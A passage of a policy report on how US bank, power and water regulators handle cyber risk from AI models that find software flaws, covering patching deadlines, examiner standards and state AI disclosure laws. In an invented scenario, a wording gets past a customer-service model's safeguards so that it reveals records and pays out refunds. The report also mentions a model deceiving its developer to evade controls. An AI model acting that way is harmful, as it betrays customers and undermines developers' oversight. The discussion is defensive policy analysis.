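Installing fixes quickly can cause failures. Between November 11 and 17, 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and a communications failure at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the country for hours. The administration said it had "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*).

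Some of the outages may still have had a similar cause. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the NSA's outage to urgent patching of flaws that AI had found. *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026) describes a Washington Sun report, based on three anonymous sources, that bank executives and the NSA gave members of Congress much the same explanation.

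The evidence is strongest for the NSA, because Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies and spoke on the record, although he did not publish a technical account. The evidence for the banks is weaker. Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI, so AI-driven patching should not be blamed for all of the week's problems. CISA's three-day deadline does not explain the NSA's haste, because the directive excludes national security systems.

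Clayton told CNN on November 22 that Americans should expect more outages as companies and agencies upgrade aging systems (Slashdot, *US Intelligence Chief Predicts More Tech Outages As Systems Undergo Upgrades*, 2026). Former security officials gave a similar warning about rushed fixes in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A patch can take down the NSA's own network, so it can take down a small utility's too.

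Suppose Millbrook needs two weeks to test the fix for its remote-access software. If it skips the tests, the fix has a 2 percent chance of cutting the control room off from the substations. If it waits, there is a 0.5 percent chance each week that someone will attack through the flaw, or about 1 percent over the two weeks. If the two events are equally harmful, Millbrook should test first. But if criminals start using an AI-built exploit and the weekly chance rises to 3 percent, the risk of waiting is about 6 percent, and Millbrook should install the fix at once.

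An attack would probably do more harm than a failed patch, which staff can often undo, so Millbrook should lean toward patching quickly. It might avoid much of both risks by switching off remote access during the tests, if it has enough crews to operate the substations by hand.

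## Banks: what supervisors require when AI raises cyber risk

Like Millbrook Electric, a bank may have to choose between testing a patch first and installing it at once. The difference is that federal examiners can inspect the bank's records and order it to change its practices. In 2026, banking supervisors warned about AI models that find software flaws and rewrote some of their guidance. Two of the supervisors also made it harder for their examiners to issue formal criticism. No banking rule entitles a bank to see an AI developer's test results.

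### Who supervises which banks

The Treasury leads federal work on protecting the financial sector, but four agencies examine banks and credit unions.

| Supervisor | Main institutions it examines |
|---|---|
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury | National banks and federal savings associations |
| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | State-chartered banks outside the Federal Reserve System |
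| Federal Reserve | State-chartered banks inside the system, and companies that own banks |
| National Credit Union Administration | Credit unions |

The OCC supervises banks that hold $16.7 trillion, or 67 percent of all US bank assets (OCC, 2026). Under the Bank Service Company Act, it can also examine some services that outside companies provide to banks.

### How a general duty becomes a specific demand

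Federal law lets supervisors act against an "unsafe or unsound practice", but Congress did not define the phrase. In August 2026, the OCC and the FDIC adopted a definition that took effect on November 2 (Federal Register, 2026).

Suppose an OCC examiner finds that Larkfield Bank, an invented national bank with $4 billion in assets and 200,000 customers, runs its payment servers on an operating system that no longer gets security fixes. Her options depend on what she can show with evidence.

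| Examiner's finding | What she must show | What Larkfield must do |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory observation | A weakness too small for the next category | Nothing |
| Matter requiring attention (MRA) | An imprudent practice that could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm in foreseeable conditions | Tell its board and correct the problem |
| Unsafe or unsound practice | An imprudent practice that is likely to cause material financial harm if it continues | Correct the problem, possibly under a formal order or with a fine |

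An examiner can also act if the practice has already done material harm or endangers the deposit insurance fund, and can issue an MRA for a violation of banking law. Ignoring an MRA is not in itself an unsafe practice, so the OCC would need separate grounds for a formal order.

The agencies wrote that a cyber vulnerability could meet these tests, depending on how severe and likely the harm is and what other protections the bank has. They gave unsupported operating systems and poor patching as examples of weaknesses that other controls may not offset.

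Suppose an attack through Larkfield's servers would wipe out a year's profits, and the chance of one is 3 percent a year. Few people would call that likely, so the examiner probably could not call the servers an unsafe practice. She could still issue an MRA, because an event can be foreseeable without being the most probable one. The agencies give the example of 2022, when examiners could have treated a steep rise in interest rates as foreseeable and so acted on the weakness that later brought down Silicon Valley Bank.

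Developers' test results could help her make the case. The OCC explains in *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) that she must rely on objective facts and share the basis for her finding with the bank. She can cite Anthropic's published report that Mythos Preview could build working attacks. A classified NSA score would be much less useful, because she probably couldn't show it to Larkfield.

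Some commenters on the rule feared that supervisors would now step in too late and neglect improbable but severe dangers. Many cyberattacks fit that description. In October, the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to scrap the new limits because of AI-enabled risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Supporters replied that examiners had been spending too much of banks' time on paperwork and process.

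The rule's wording leaves examiners room to act on weaknesses like Larkfield's servers, but they may do so less often. PwC's *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran sanctions* (2026) predicts that the rule will make an already sharp decline in new MRAs last. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule and applies its own thresholds, so a large banking group can face two different tests for the same weakness.

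### What the Treasury has assessed

The Treasury has studied AI in finance mainly through interviews and public comments. The 2023 executive order required it to publish a report on managing AI-related cybersecurity risks in finance, which came out in March 2024. Officials held 42 interviews for the report with financial firms, technology companies and others. They found a growing gap between large banks, which could build their own AI systems, and small ones, which relied on suppliers and had less data for training fraud detectors. A broader report in December 2024 drew on written public comments.

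The Treasury also had to produce one of the sector assessments that GAO found incomplete. Its January 2025 risk plan for the financial sector listed cloud services, supply chains and AI as top risks, according to a CryptoSlate timeline.

The same timeline lists a public-private initiative on AI and cybersecurity in February 2026 and the launch of the AI Innovation Series, a set of meetings, in March. The third meeting, on April 27, covered cybersecurity and risk management. Banks, insurers, technology firms and regulators took part, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2026).

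Interviews and meetings are a good way to learn how banks use AI and what worries them, but they can't establish how likely an AI-assisted attack on a payment system is to succeed. The Treasury does not appear to have published any tests that measure this. A bank that wants such evidence has to get it from developers or from testers like UK AISI, whose simulations do not imitate a bank.

### How supervisors responded to Mythos

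On April 7, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called bank chief executives to an urgent meeting at the Treasury. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that they wanted banks to know about the risks from Mythos and similar models and to take precautions. White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

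Few test results have reached operators so quickly. *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, describes the meeting as a private briefing for the heads of five systemically important banks, whose failure could endanger the whole financial system. Other banks had to rely on news reports and Anthropic's public account, and the warning created no new legal duty for any of them.

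The supervisors' later warnings were public. In a May report, the OCC listed cybersecurity threats, data poisoning (tampering with the data an AI system learns from) and the difficulty of checking advanced AI among its concerns. Goodwin, in *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), interprets the report as a sign of more guidance to come. In September, the Federal Reserve warned that frontier models can reportedly find unknown flaws and chain several into one attack, according to eWeek's *Fed Warns AI Can Chain Cyber Exploits*.

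The Federal Reserve's September report also acknowledged that an inspector general had rated its own information security program "not effective" in 2025, mostly because of weak governance. This matters to banks because an examiner's file can describe exactly where a bank is vulnerable. In July, the agencies agreed to protect highly sensitive material better, for example by reading it at the bank instead of copying it to their own systems. They also promised to tell banks about breaches of confidential supervisory information within 72 hours, unless the law prevents it (Federal Reserve, *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information*, 2026). *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (Pape, 2026) points out that banks cannot enforce that promise.

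By October, banking regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks, six people told Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's top supervisor, wanted boards and managers to work actively to prevent cyber incidents, but wanted oversight to reflect a bank's size and complexity (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*).

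### Which rules are in force

A developer's test results could matter under four sets of rules and guidance. The table shows their status in early December 2026.

| Subject | In force | Legal effect | Changes under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside suppliers | Joint guidance from June 2023 | Non-binding | Replacement proposed in September 2026 |
| Oversight of models | Joint guidance from April 2026, and an OCC framework for examiners from November 2026 | Non-binding | OCC plans regular updates to its framework |
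| Vulnerability repair | General duty to operate safely, which the OCC and FDIC now apply through their November rule | Binding | OCC has proposed limiting MRAs for violations of law |
| Serious incidents | Notice to the supervisor within 36 hours | Binding | None in the OCC's list of 2026 bulletins |

The 2023 supplier guidance covers the whole relationship with a supplier, from planning and background checks to contracts, monitoring and termination, according to Reg Report's *Guidance for risk management in third-party relationships issued by agencies* (2023). The agencies will withdraw it only when they finish its replacement, which is open for comment until December 16, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

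The proposal drops detailed lists of what to consider in contracts and monitoring. It accepts that a newer supplier may be unable to share everything a bank asks for, if other factors compensate, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). This is realistic, since a small bank can't force a large AI company to disclose information. But it could also weaken one of the bank's best arguments in a negotiation, that its regulator expects to see the information.

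The April guidance on models does not cover generative AI, which produces text or other content, or agentic AI, which takes actions. A chatbot is therefore outside its scope at a bank of any size. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* explains that the guidance does cover other AI models, such as many used in credit scoring. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) describes the guidance as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, so Larkfield is outside its main audience.

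The OCC (2026) partly filled this gap on November 4 with a framework that helps examiners assess generative and agentic AI. Its 16 components include suppliers, cybersecurity and testing. Its main principle is that controls should depend on the possible consequences of a failure, so a simple program that can start payments may need more control than an advanced model that only drafts memos. Examiners may use the framework but are not supposed to treat AI as a separate category of risk.

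The OCC's cybersecurity examination program, the subject of a new bulletin on September 21, gives examiners procedures for checking a bank's defenses. When the OCC introduced the program in 2023, it said the program created no new regulatory expectations, according to ICBA's *OCC Releases Cybersecurity Supervision Work Program* (2023). Banks have no equivalent of the three-day patching deadline that CISA set for federal agencies.

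Gold Eagle, the Treasury-led clearinghouse, could eventually influence what examiners look for. Consumer Finance Monitor expects that supervisors may come to see using Gold Eagle's information as sound practice. Supervisors would struggle to make participation mandatory on that basis, because the OCC and the FDIC wrote in their new rule that prudence does not require a bank to follow best practices. They could more easily criticize a bank that ignored a warning about its own payment software.

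### When an AI supplier discloses a safeguard failure

Suppose Larkfield uses Alder, the invented AI model, to answer customers' messages. Alder can look up accounts and refund fees of up to $500 without a person's approval. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, the developer tells Larkfield and Alder's other users that a certain wording gets past the model's safeguards almost every time. Someone who used this wording in a message might get Alder to reveal other people's records or pay out refunds.

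This news does not start the 36-hour period for notifying the regulator. Under the notification rule, an incident means actual harm to a computer system or its data, and the period starts only when the bank determines that an incident has seriously disrupted its business or is reasonably likely to do so. But Larkfield must still operate safely and is responsible for regulated banking work its suppliers do. It should cut off Alder's access to accounts and refunds that morning, then search its records for suspicious conversations. No rule requires those exact steps, but an examiner would probably ask why a bank had not taken them.

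On Tuesday, Larkfield's staff discover that a stranger obtained the records of 40 customers. That is an incident, but it probably affects too few of the bank's 200,000 customers to trigger the 36-hour rule. Separate federal guidelines on customer information still call for prompt notice to the OCC, and for notice to those customers if misuse has occurred or is reasonably possible.

On Wednesday, the intruder uses the stolen information to get into the payment system and disable it. At 4 p.m., managers determine that most customers will be unable to send money the next day. Larkfield must notify the OCC as soon as possible, and no later than 4 a.m. on Friday.

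Larkfield may ask the developer:

- which versions of Alder have the weakness
- when the developer discovered it, and whether anyone has exploited it
- how often the wording worked in tests, before and after any fix
- for the records of Larkfield's own conversations with Alder

The contract mostly determines whether the developer has to answer. The notification rule requires certain suppliers to tell a bank about an incident that seriously disrupts, or is likely to disrupt, their services for four hours or more. Alder's service never went down, so the developer probably didn't have to notify the bank on Monday. The rule may never apply to the developer, because it covers services under the Bank Service Company Act, and it is unclear whether a general-purpose AI model counts.

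Without a contractual right, Larkfield cannot compel the developer to share its red team's full report, the wording itself or a date for the fix. The developer can reasonably withhold the wording, but it has much weaker reasons to withhold the success rate after the fix, which Larkfield needs to decide whether to reconnect Alder. If the developer refuses, Larkfield's main remedy is to stop using the model. The bank would have had more bargaining power before signing, when it could have asked for 24-hour notice of serious safeguard failures and a summary of each retest.

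If the Act covers the developer's service, the OCC could try to examine it, but Larkfield might not see everything the examiners learned. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026), a May report from trade groups, presents the Act as a way to hold suppliers accountable and describes the confidentiality of supervisory information as a challenge.

The same wording could also help criminals attack a bank that has never used Alder. That bank has no contract with the developer and might never hear about it.

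### Early access and community banks

JPMorganChase was a launch partner for Mythos Preview, so it could search its own software for flaws before criminals had a comparable model. A bank that large writes much of its own code and employs engineers who can fix it.

Larkfield would get much less from the same access. Like most community banks, it rents its account, payment and online banking systems from a core provider, a company that runs them for many banks. Larkfield could use Mythos to check its own network settings, but it probably has no right to inspect the provider's code and no way to patch it. Giving the model to the core provider would help Larkfield more, as with Millbrook and its software maker.

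Larkfield would have to trust the provider to find and fix the flaws. Regulators have said that core providers sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt the banks' background checks (Campbell, 2026, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*). Switching providers may not be easy either. The OCC noted in a request for information that continued consolidation among core providers can reduce competition. The September 2026 package included a joint statement on supervising core providers' services to community banks.

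The FDIC also wants an independent body to help certify bank suppliers, according to Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026). That could spare thousands of small banks from separately asking suppliers the same questions. A certificate would be useful for AI only if it expired or changed when the supplier switched to a new model or discovered a safeguard failure.

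Community banks also see examiners less often. Under a September 2026 rule, nearly 200 more banks may move from a 12-month to an 18-month cycle of on-site examinations, according to Law360's *Regulators Expand Examination Cycle For More Banks*. A bank on the longer cycle that was last examined in March 2026, just before the Mythos announcement, might not be examined again until September 2027, and downloadable models can catch up with restricted ones in much less time than that.

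Shared suppliers weaken the usually reasonable case for supervising small banks more lightly, which is that the failure of one does limited damage. If a flaw in one core provider's software cost each of 500 banks a modest amount, the loss might not count as material at any of them, even though the total was large. The OCC and the FDIC acknowledged that their new rule did not focus on risks to the whole financial system. Examining core providers more closely, and getting developers' findings to them first, would probably protect community banks better than visiting each bank more often.

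## Electric and water utilities: what the rules require

Large power companies must fix their software by set deadlines, whereas bank examiners judge whether a bank does so soon enough. The power companies have up to 70 days to install a fix or write a plan for managing without it, far longer than an AI model may need to build an attack. Water systems have no federal patching deadline. None of the main cyber rules in either sector mentions AI developers' test results.

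### The Department of Energy's 2024 assessment

The Department of Energy published a summary of its initial AI assessment for the energy sector on April 29, 2024 (DOE, 2024). The assessment was one of the 17 sector assessments that GAO found incomplete. ExecutiveGov lists four categories of risk. Three match the types in CISA's guide (failures without an attack, attacks on AI and attacks that use AI), and the fourth is tampering with AI software before it reaches the company. A separate category for tampering makes sense for utilities because they buy most of their software and can't easily tell whether someone altered a model before delivery.

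The department concluded that AI could improve energy security but could also be used as a weapon, and that even well-meant uses could create new weaknesses or mislead decision-makers, according to S&P Global. It planned to hold listening sessions with the industry that summer and publish an updated assessment later in the year. It is unclear whether the update came out, and the requirement to produce one every year ended in January 2025.

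An update would probably have to treat attacks that use AI as a much bigger danger. In 2026 a version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack that included operational technology, which no model had done before. In October, *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reported on further research that also suggests the danger has grown.

The department also uses AI for defense. Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026) quotes officials who say AI has helped find weaknesses in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another. This work could help with dangers that spread between sectors, but it doesn't measure how likely an attack on a utility is.

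### Who writes the rules for power companies

The Department of Energy leads the sector, but Congress gave a private body the job of writing the grid's binding cyber standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) has held that job since 2006. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), an independent regulator within the department, supervises NERC and can approve its standards, send them back or order it to address a problem. FERC, NERC and six regional organizations enforce the standards, and fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day.

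The standards protect the bulk electric system, mainly large power plants, high-voltage lines and the control centers that run them. Companies rate each of their computer systems as high, medium or low impact, based on how much its loss could harm the grid. The strictest rules apply only to high- and medium-impact systems.

A large transmission substation at Millbrook Electric, the invented utility, might contain medium-impact systems. The small substations that serve neighborhoods are probably outside the federal standards because federal law leaves local distribution to the states, with exceptions such as automatic systems that can cut off 300 megawatts of demand to protect the grid. Millbrook could therefore face a federal deadline for addressing a flaw in its remote-access software at one substation but not for the same flaw at another.

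### The 70-day patching timetable

NERC's *CIP-007-6*, the patching standard in force, requires a company to check at least once every 35 days which newly released security patches apply to its systems. The company then has 35 days to install each relevant patch or write a dated plan for reducing the danger another way.

Suppose Millbrook finishes an evaluation on the morning of June 1, and the maker of its remote-access software releases a fix that afternoon. Millbrook has until July 6 to evaluate the fix and until August 10, 70 days after the release, to install it or write a plan. If fixes come out at random times, the average wait for an evaluation is 17.5 days, so the typical limit is about 52 days.

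The wait may also continue past August 10. If Millbrook writes a plan, it chooses the completion date, and the standard does not limit how late that date can be. One of Millbrook's senior managers can approve an extension. Millbrook could reasonably wait for a planned shutdown in October if it carries out the precautions in its plan.

The revised patching standard keeps both 35-day periods, according to the text of NERC's *CIP-007-7*. FERC approved 11 revised cyber standards in March 2026, and the patching standard, CIP-007-7.1, takes effect on July 1, 2028, according to the *CMEP September 2026 Update Letter* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional enforcers. Companies may adopt the new standards early, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP August 2026 Update Letter* (2026).

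NERC submitted the revised standards in July 2024, four years before enforcement begins. The order approving them appeared in the Federal Register on March 24, 2026, two weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

### How the timetable compares with AI attacks

In POWER Magazine's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026), the equipment maker Siemens Energy says AI needs 15 minutes to exploit a vulnerability. The 70-day limit is about 6,700 times as long. Siemens Energy sells to utilities and benefits if they worry about this, and 15 minutes probably describes an easy case. But Mythos Preview built an exploit for Anthropic's engineers overnight, and if that took 12 hours, the limit is still 140 times as long.

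A working exploit is not yet a blackout. The attacker still has to reach Millbrook's network, get to the controllers and know what to do with them. What matters to Millbrook is how likely someone is to do all this before it installs the fix. If the chance of a successful attack is p per week, the chance of at least one in d days is

1 − (1 − p)^(d/7)

The table uses the weekly chances from Millbrook's earlier patching decision, which are 0.5 percent normally and 3 percent once criminals start using an AI-built exploit.

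| Days until Millbrook installs the fix | If the weekly chance is 0.5% | If the weekly chance is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (CISA's shortest deadline for federal agencies) | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| 30 | 2% | 12% |
| 70 | 5% | 26% |

A utility that uses all 70 days takes a modest risk in the first case and a serious one in the second. The rule allows the same time in both cases, but CISA's deadlines for federal agencies take into account whether attackers are already using the flaw.

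No practical patching deadline is short enough to stop a 15-minute exploit, so Millbrook also needs temporary precautions, such as switching off remote access on the day the flaw becomes public. The patching standard does not require any such precaution before the company writes its plan, which could be on day 70. Other standards require permanent defenses, such as controlled entry points to the network. From October 2028, another standard will phase in monitoring inside the most important networks, which could help catch an intruder who got in before the patch was installed.

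### Why operational technology is hard to patch

The deadlines are long because a substation controller may have to run continuously, and restarting it at the wrong moment to install a patch could cut off power. Utilities often keep such equipment for decades. Many also lack a spare system for testing patches, and the equipment's maker may refuse to support a controller if the utility installs a patch without the maker's approval.

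The patching standard covers only systems that can be updated and have a source of patches, so it sets no deadline for an old controller whose maker has gone out of business. If Alder, the invented AI model, found a flaw in that controller, Millbrook could address it only by isolating or replacing the controller, but the standard would not require either.

Old equipment also makes other rules hard to meet. Since 2008, a company whose equipment can't meet certain requirements has been able to apply for an exception if it proposes an alternative protection and a plan to stop needing the exception. The revised standards replace this process with the phrase "per system capability", which lets a company decide for itself that its equipment can't meet a requirement and choose an alternative.

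FERC (2026) worried that the change would remove transparency and meaningful oversight. It approved the standards but ordered NERC to write criteria for using the exception, make companies report when they use it, and give the commission anonymized totals every year. It did not require companies to get approval first. The exception applies to basic defenses such as closing unneeded network connections and logging suspicious events. These defenses are especially important where patches come late, so regulators could use the reports to see where the grid is weakest.

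The revised standards also make it easier to use virtualization, which means running several software-based computers on one physical machine. Millbrook could patch a virtual copy of a control system, test it, and switch back to the old copy if something went wrong, so it would have fewer reasons to delay patches. But the host machine becomes a more valuable target, and Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) notes that platforms run with a supplier's support may bring additional duties to manage supplier risk.

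### Vulnerability assessments and suppliers

Power companies also have to look for weaknesses themselves. The current standard, CIP-010-4, requires them to assess high- and medium-impact systems at least every 15 months, though this can be a review on paper. High-impact systems also need an active test at least every 36 months, usually in a test environment. AI models can improve a great deal between assessments, as they can between bank examinations.

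A third standard, CIP-013-2, requires a company buying high- or medium-impact systems to have a process for getting the supplier to disclose known vulnerabilities in its products, report security incidents and help respond to them. The company must also plan how to check that software is genuine. Texas RE's *Security Patch Management* treats the patching rule as part of the same effort, because attackers often get in through flaws in suppliers' software.

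The supplier standard binds the power company, not the supplier. It does not require the company to renegotiate existing contracts, and enforcers do not judge whether the supplier keeps its promises. Millbrook could therefore comply even if it asked for prompt disclosure and did not get it.

FERC saw gaps in the supplier rules and in September 2025 ordered NERC to fix them. NERC has 18 months from the date the order took effect, until about May 2027. The changes must also extend the rules to certain equipment that shares a network with important systems.

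The rules for low-impact systems are lighter, with no patching deadline and no regular vulnerability assessment. Companies already have to control suppliers' remote access to these systems. A stronger standard, which FERC (2026) approved, will take effect in July 2029 and add protections such as checking the identity of remote users. FERC estimated that the standard would cost each of 406 small companies about $34,000 over three years.

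### AI tools inside power companies' networks

On October 13, 2026, FERC's staff published lessons from a year of confidential audits. The staff found that power companies were using more AI tools in networks covered by the cyber standards. Ampyx Cyber, a consulting firm that advises utilities on these standards, reports in *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* that most companies had the tools under control but differed in how they handled the tools' access to systems and sensitive information.

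The staff's examples were ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Their report linked these tools to existing rules on who may access important systems and information about them, and did not create a new standard. For example, if a Millbrook engineer connects an AI assistant to a folder of network diagrams, the assistant could show the diagrams to employees without permission to see them.

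A harder problem, described in Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP*, is that a supplier can replace the model behind a product name without the utility requesting any change. Utilities approve a tool on the assumption that it will stay roughly the same until the next review. The consultancy suggests that a new model version should reopen the approval, and that the utility should record the version, its own checks and how it would return to the previous version. This is sensible, because a test of Alder's safeguards in March provides little evidence about the version Millbrook's engineers use in September.

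FERC also found two cases, unrelated to AI, in which one control center ran power plants for several companies and each company had rated its own systems as low impact. If a contractor controls five 400-megawatt plants, for example, no single plant reaches the 1,500-megawatt threshold for a medium-impact control center, but together they produce 2,000 megawatts. If everyone rates the systems as low impact, the patching deadlines do not apply to the control center, even though losing it could be far more serious than losing any one plant.

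NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (January 2026) reviews whether the standards as a whole provide enough basic protection against emerging and future risks. It is a plan for improvement and does not itself add duties. States can act faster on utilities' use of AI. New York regulators warned of the risks of "growing dependency" on AI, according to *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026). They ordered 12 electric, gas and water utilities to report every use of AI by November 16 and explain how they govern it (Ampyx Cyber, *New York Utility AI Inventory Order*).

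### What the joint guidance asks of suppliers

The most detailed official advice on AI in control systems is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA wrote it with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from six other countries. The dangers it describes include AI models that become less accurate as a physical process changes, and AI that bypasses safety procedures. It advises against letting large language models make safety decisions and recommends that people remain responsible for those decisions.

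The guidance recognizes that AI often arrives inside equipment a utility was buying anyway. It therefore advises operators to demand openness from suppliers about:

- which AI features a product contains, and how the supplier built them in
- where the software and models come from
- how the supplier will use the operator's data
- whether the product needs an outside connection
- whether the operator can turn the AI features off

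The option to turn AI off may be the most valuable of these. If someone found a wording that made Alder give dangerous switching advice, Millbrook could return to its old procedures that day, as long as the equipment still worked without Alder and the staff remembered how to run it that way.

All of this is voluntary, and NERC's mandatory supplier standard may not cover every AI model a utility uses. The standard applies to systems whose failure or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes, and to certain systems that protect them. It would clearly cover a model that opens circuit breakers, but might not cover one that only advises an operator.

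### Why water systems have fewer duties

Water systems are more likely than large power companies to be small public bodies with no cybersecurity staff. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is the lead federal agency for the water sector, but no organization like NERC writes binding cybersecurity standards for it.

| Duty | Power: high and medium impact | Power: low impact | Water systems serving more than 3,300 people |
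|---|---|---|---|
| Install patches | Up to 70 days, or write a plan | No deadline | No deadline |
| Look for weaknesses | Every 15 months | No set interval | Every 5 years, within a wider risk assessment |
| Manage suppliers | Plan for risks when buying | Control remote access | No specific duty |

The main federal requirements for water systems come from America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018. The systems it covers must assess their risks, including the security of their computers and automated controls, and then write an emergency plan within six months. They must review both every five years. Most of the country's roughly 50,000 community water systems are too small to be covered, and the law does not apply to wastewater plants.

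The hypothetical river plant that serves 60,000 people had to finish its latest assessment by December 31, 2025, just over three months before Mythos Preview appeared. The manager could update her estimate of the risk of an AI-assisted break-in at any time, but the law does not require another review until the end of 2030.

The plant certifies to the EPA that it has done the assessment, but it doesn't send the assessment itself. This keeps a list of weak points out of a federal database but also makes it hard for the EPA to judge the quality of the work. In May 2024, the agency reported that more than 70 percent of the systems it had inspected since the previous September were violating the law's basic requirements, and that some had never changed their default passwords.

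### The failed attempt to add cyber checks

In March 2023, the EPA tried to go further by adding cybersecurity to state inspections of water systems. States already inspect these systems, usually every three years, to check that their equipment and operation are safe. The EPA issued a memorandum that interpreted "equipment" to include operational technology, so that state inspectors would have to check its cybersecurity and make water systems fix significant weaknesses.

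Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and two water industry associations joined them. They argued that the EPA had created a new duty without the required public notice and comment, and that the cost would fall on small systems and their customers. They also doubted that inspectors trained in sanitation could judge a computer network. A federal appeals court put the memorandum on hold in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October, before the court ruled on whether it was lawful.

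The EPA had a good practical argument, since a hacker who changes a chemical dose can make water as unsafe as a broken pump can. Its legal position was weaker because a memorandum was a risky way to impose such a large duty. A formal rule would have had a better chance of surviving a legal challenge.

In November 2023, weeks after the withdrawal, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. CISA blamed poor password security and a connection to the internet, both of which an inspector could have noticed without much expertise.

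The EPA can still enforce the 2018 law and act in emergencies, and it offers training and advice. States can set their own requirements. The American Water Works Association, one of the groups that fought the memorandum, supports an industry-led body that would write standards for the EPA to approve, much as NERC does for FERC. That could produce more realistic rules, but cost would be a problem. One new standard for low-impact power systems costs a small company about $34,000, and a town with 4,000 residents might struggle to pay for several like it.

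### Where developers' test results could fit

NERC's supplier standard, which includes a process for disclosing known vulnerabilities, comes closest to requiring utilities to use developers' results. If Millbrook bought Alder to help control the grid, it could argue that this process covers the wording that defeats Alder's safeguards. But the standard would not cover Alder's success in breaking into a simulated utility, because that result describes a danger to every utility, not a defect in something Millbrook bought. A water system could consider the result in its five-year assessment, but the law does not require water systems to look for such evidence or developers to provide it.

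Information is more likely to flow from utilities to federal agencies than the other way. A single attack on a utility can require reports to several agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*. A developer's tests could help officials before an attack, unlike these reports, which help afterward.

Power companies have good channels for receiving warnings. NERC can send alerts to every company on its register, and it runs an information-sharing center that qualified utilities can join for free. The center keeps its work separate from enforcement, so a company can describe a weakness there without reporting itself to enforcement staff. A developer or federal agency could use these channels to describe what a new AI model can do without revealing a working attack.

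NERC could also account for such a warning in its patching rule. If credible tests showed that AI could exploit a newly disclosed flaw, NERC could require temporary protections within a few days and keep the 70 days for the patch itself. Millbrook would then have to disconnect its remote-access software quickly, but would still have time to test the patch before installing it in a working substation.

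## Disclosure duties: state laws in force and bills in Congress

The federal rules for banks, power companies and water systems apply to operators, so they can't require an AI developer to disclose its test results. States have begun to require some disclosure. California has required the largest developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments since January 1, 2026, and New York's law takes effect a year later. Three proposals in Congress would go further and let the government block dangerous models, but Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026.

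### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The rescinded federal reporting duty used the same threshold. Unlike Commerce's 2024 proposal, SB 53 also counts the computing a developer uses for later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", companies that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

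A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that covers how it assesses catastrophic risks, what it does when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, and how it protects model weights from theft. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

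A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight", or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

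The wording on cyberattacks leaves out much of what worries infrastructure officials. If a criminal tells Alder, the invented model, to black out a city and leaves it to work unsupervised, the attack probably counts, but the same blackout probably doesn't count if he directs each step.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services after discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law counts these events as incidents:

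- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights
- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A theft of Alder's weights is therefore not a reportable incident until somebody gets hurt. That seems like a mistake, because a warning would be most useful in the weeks between the theft and the first attack.

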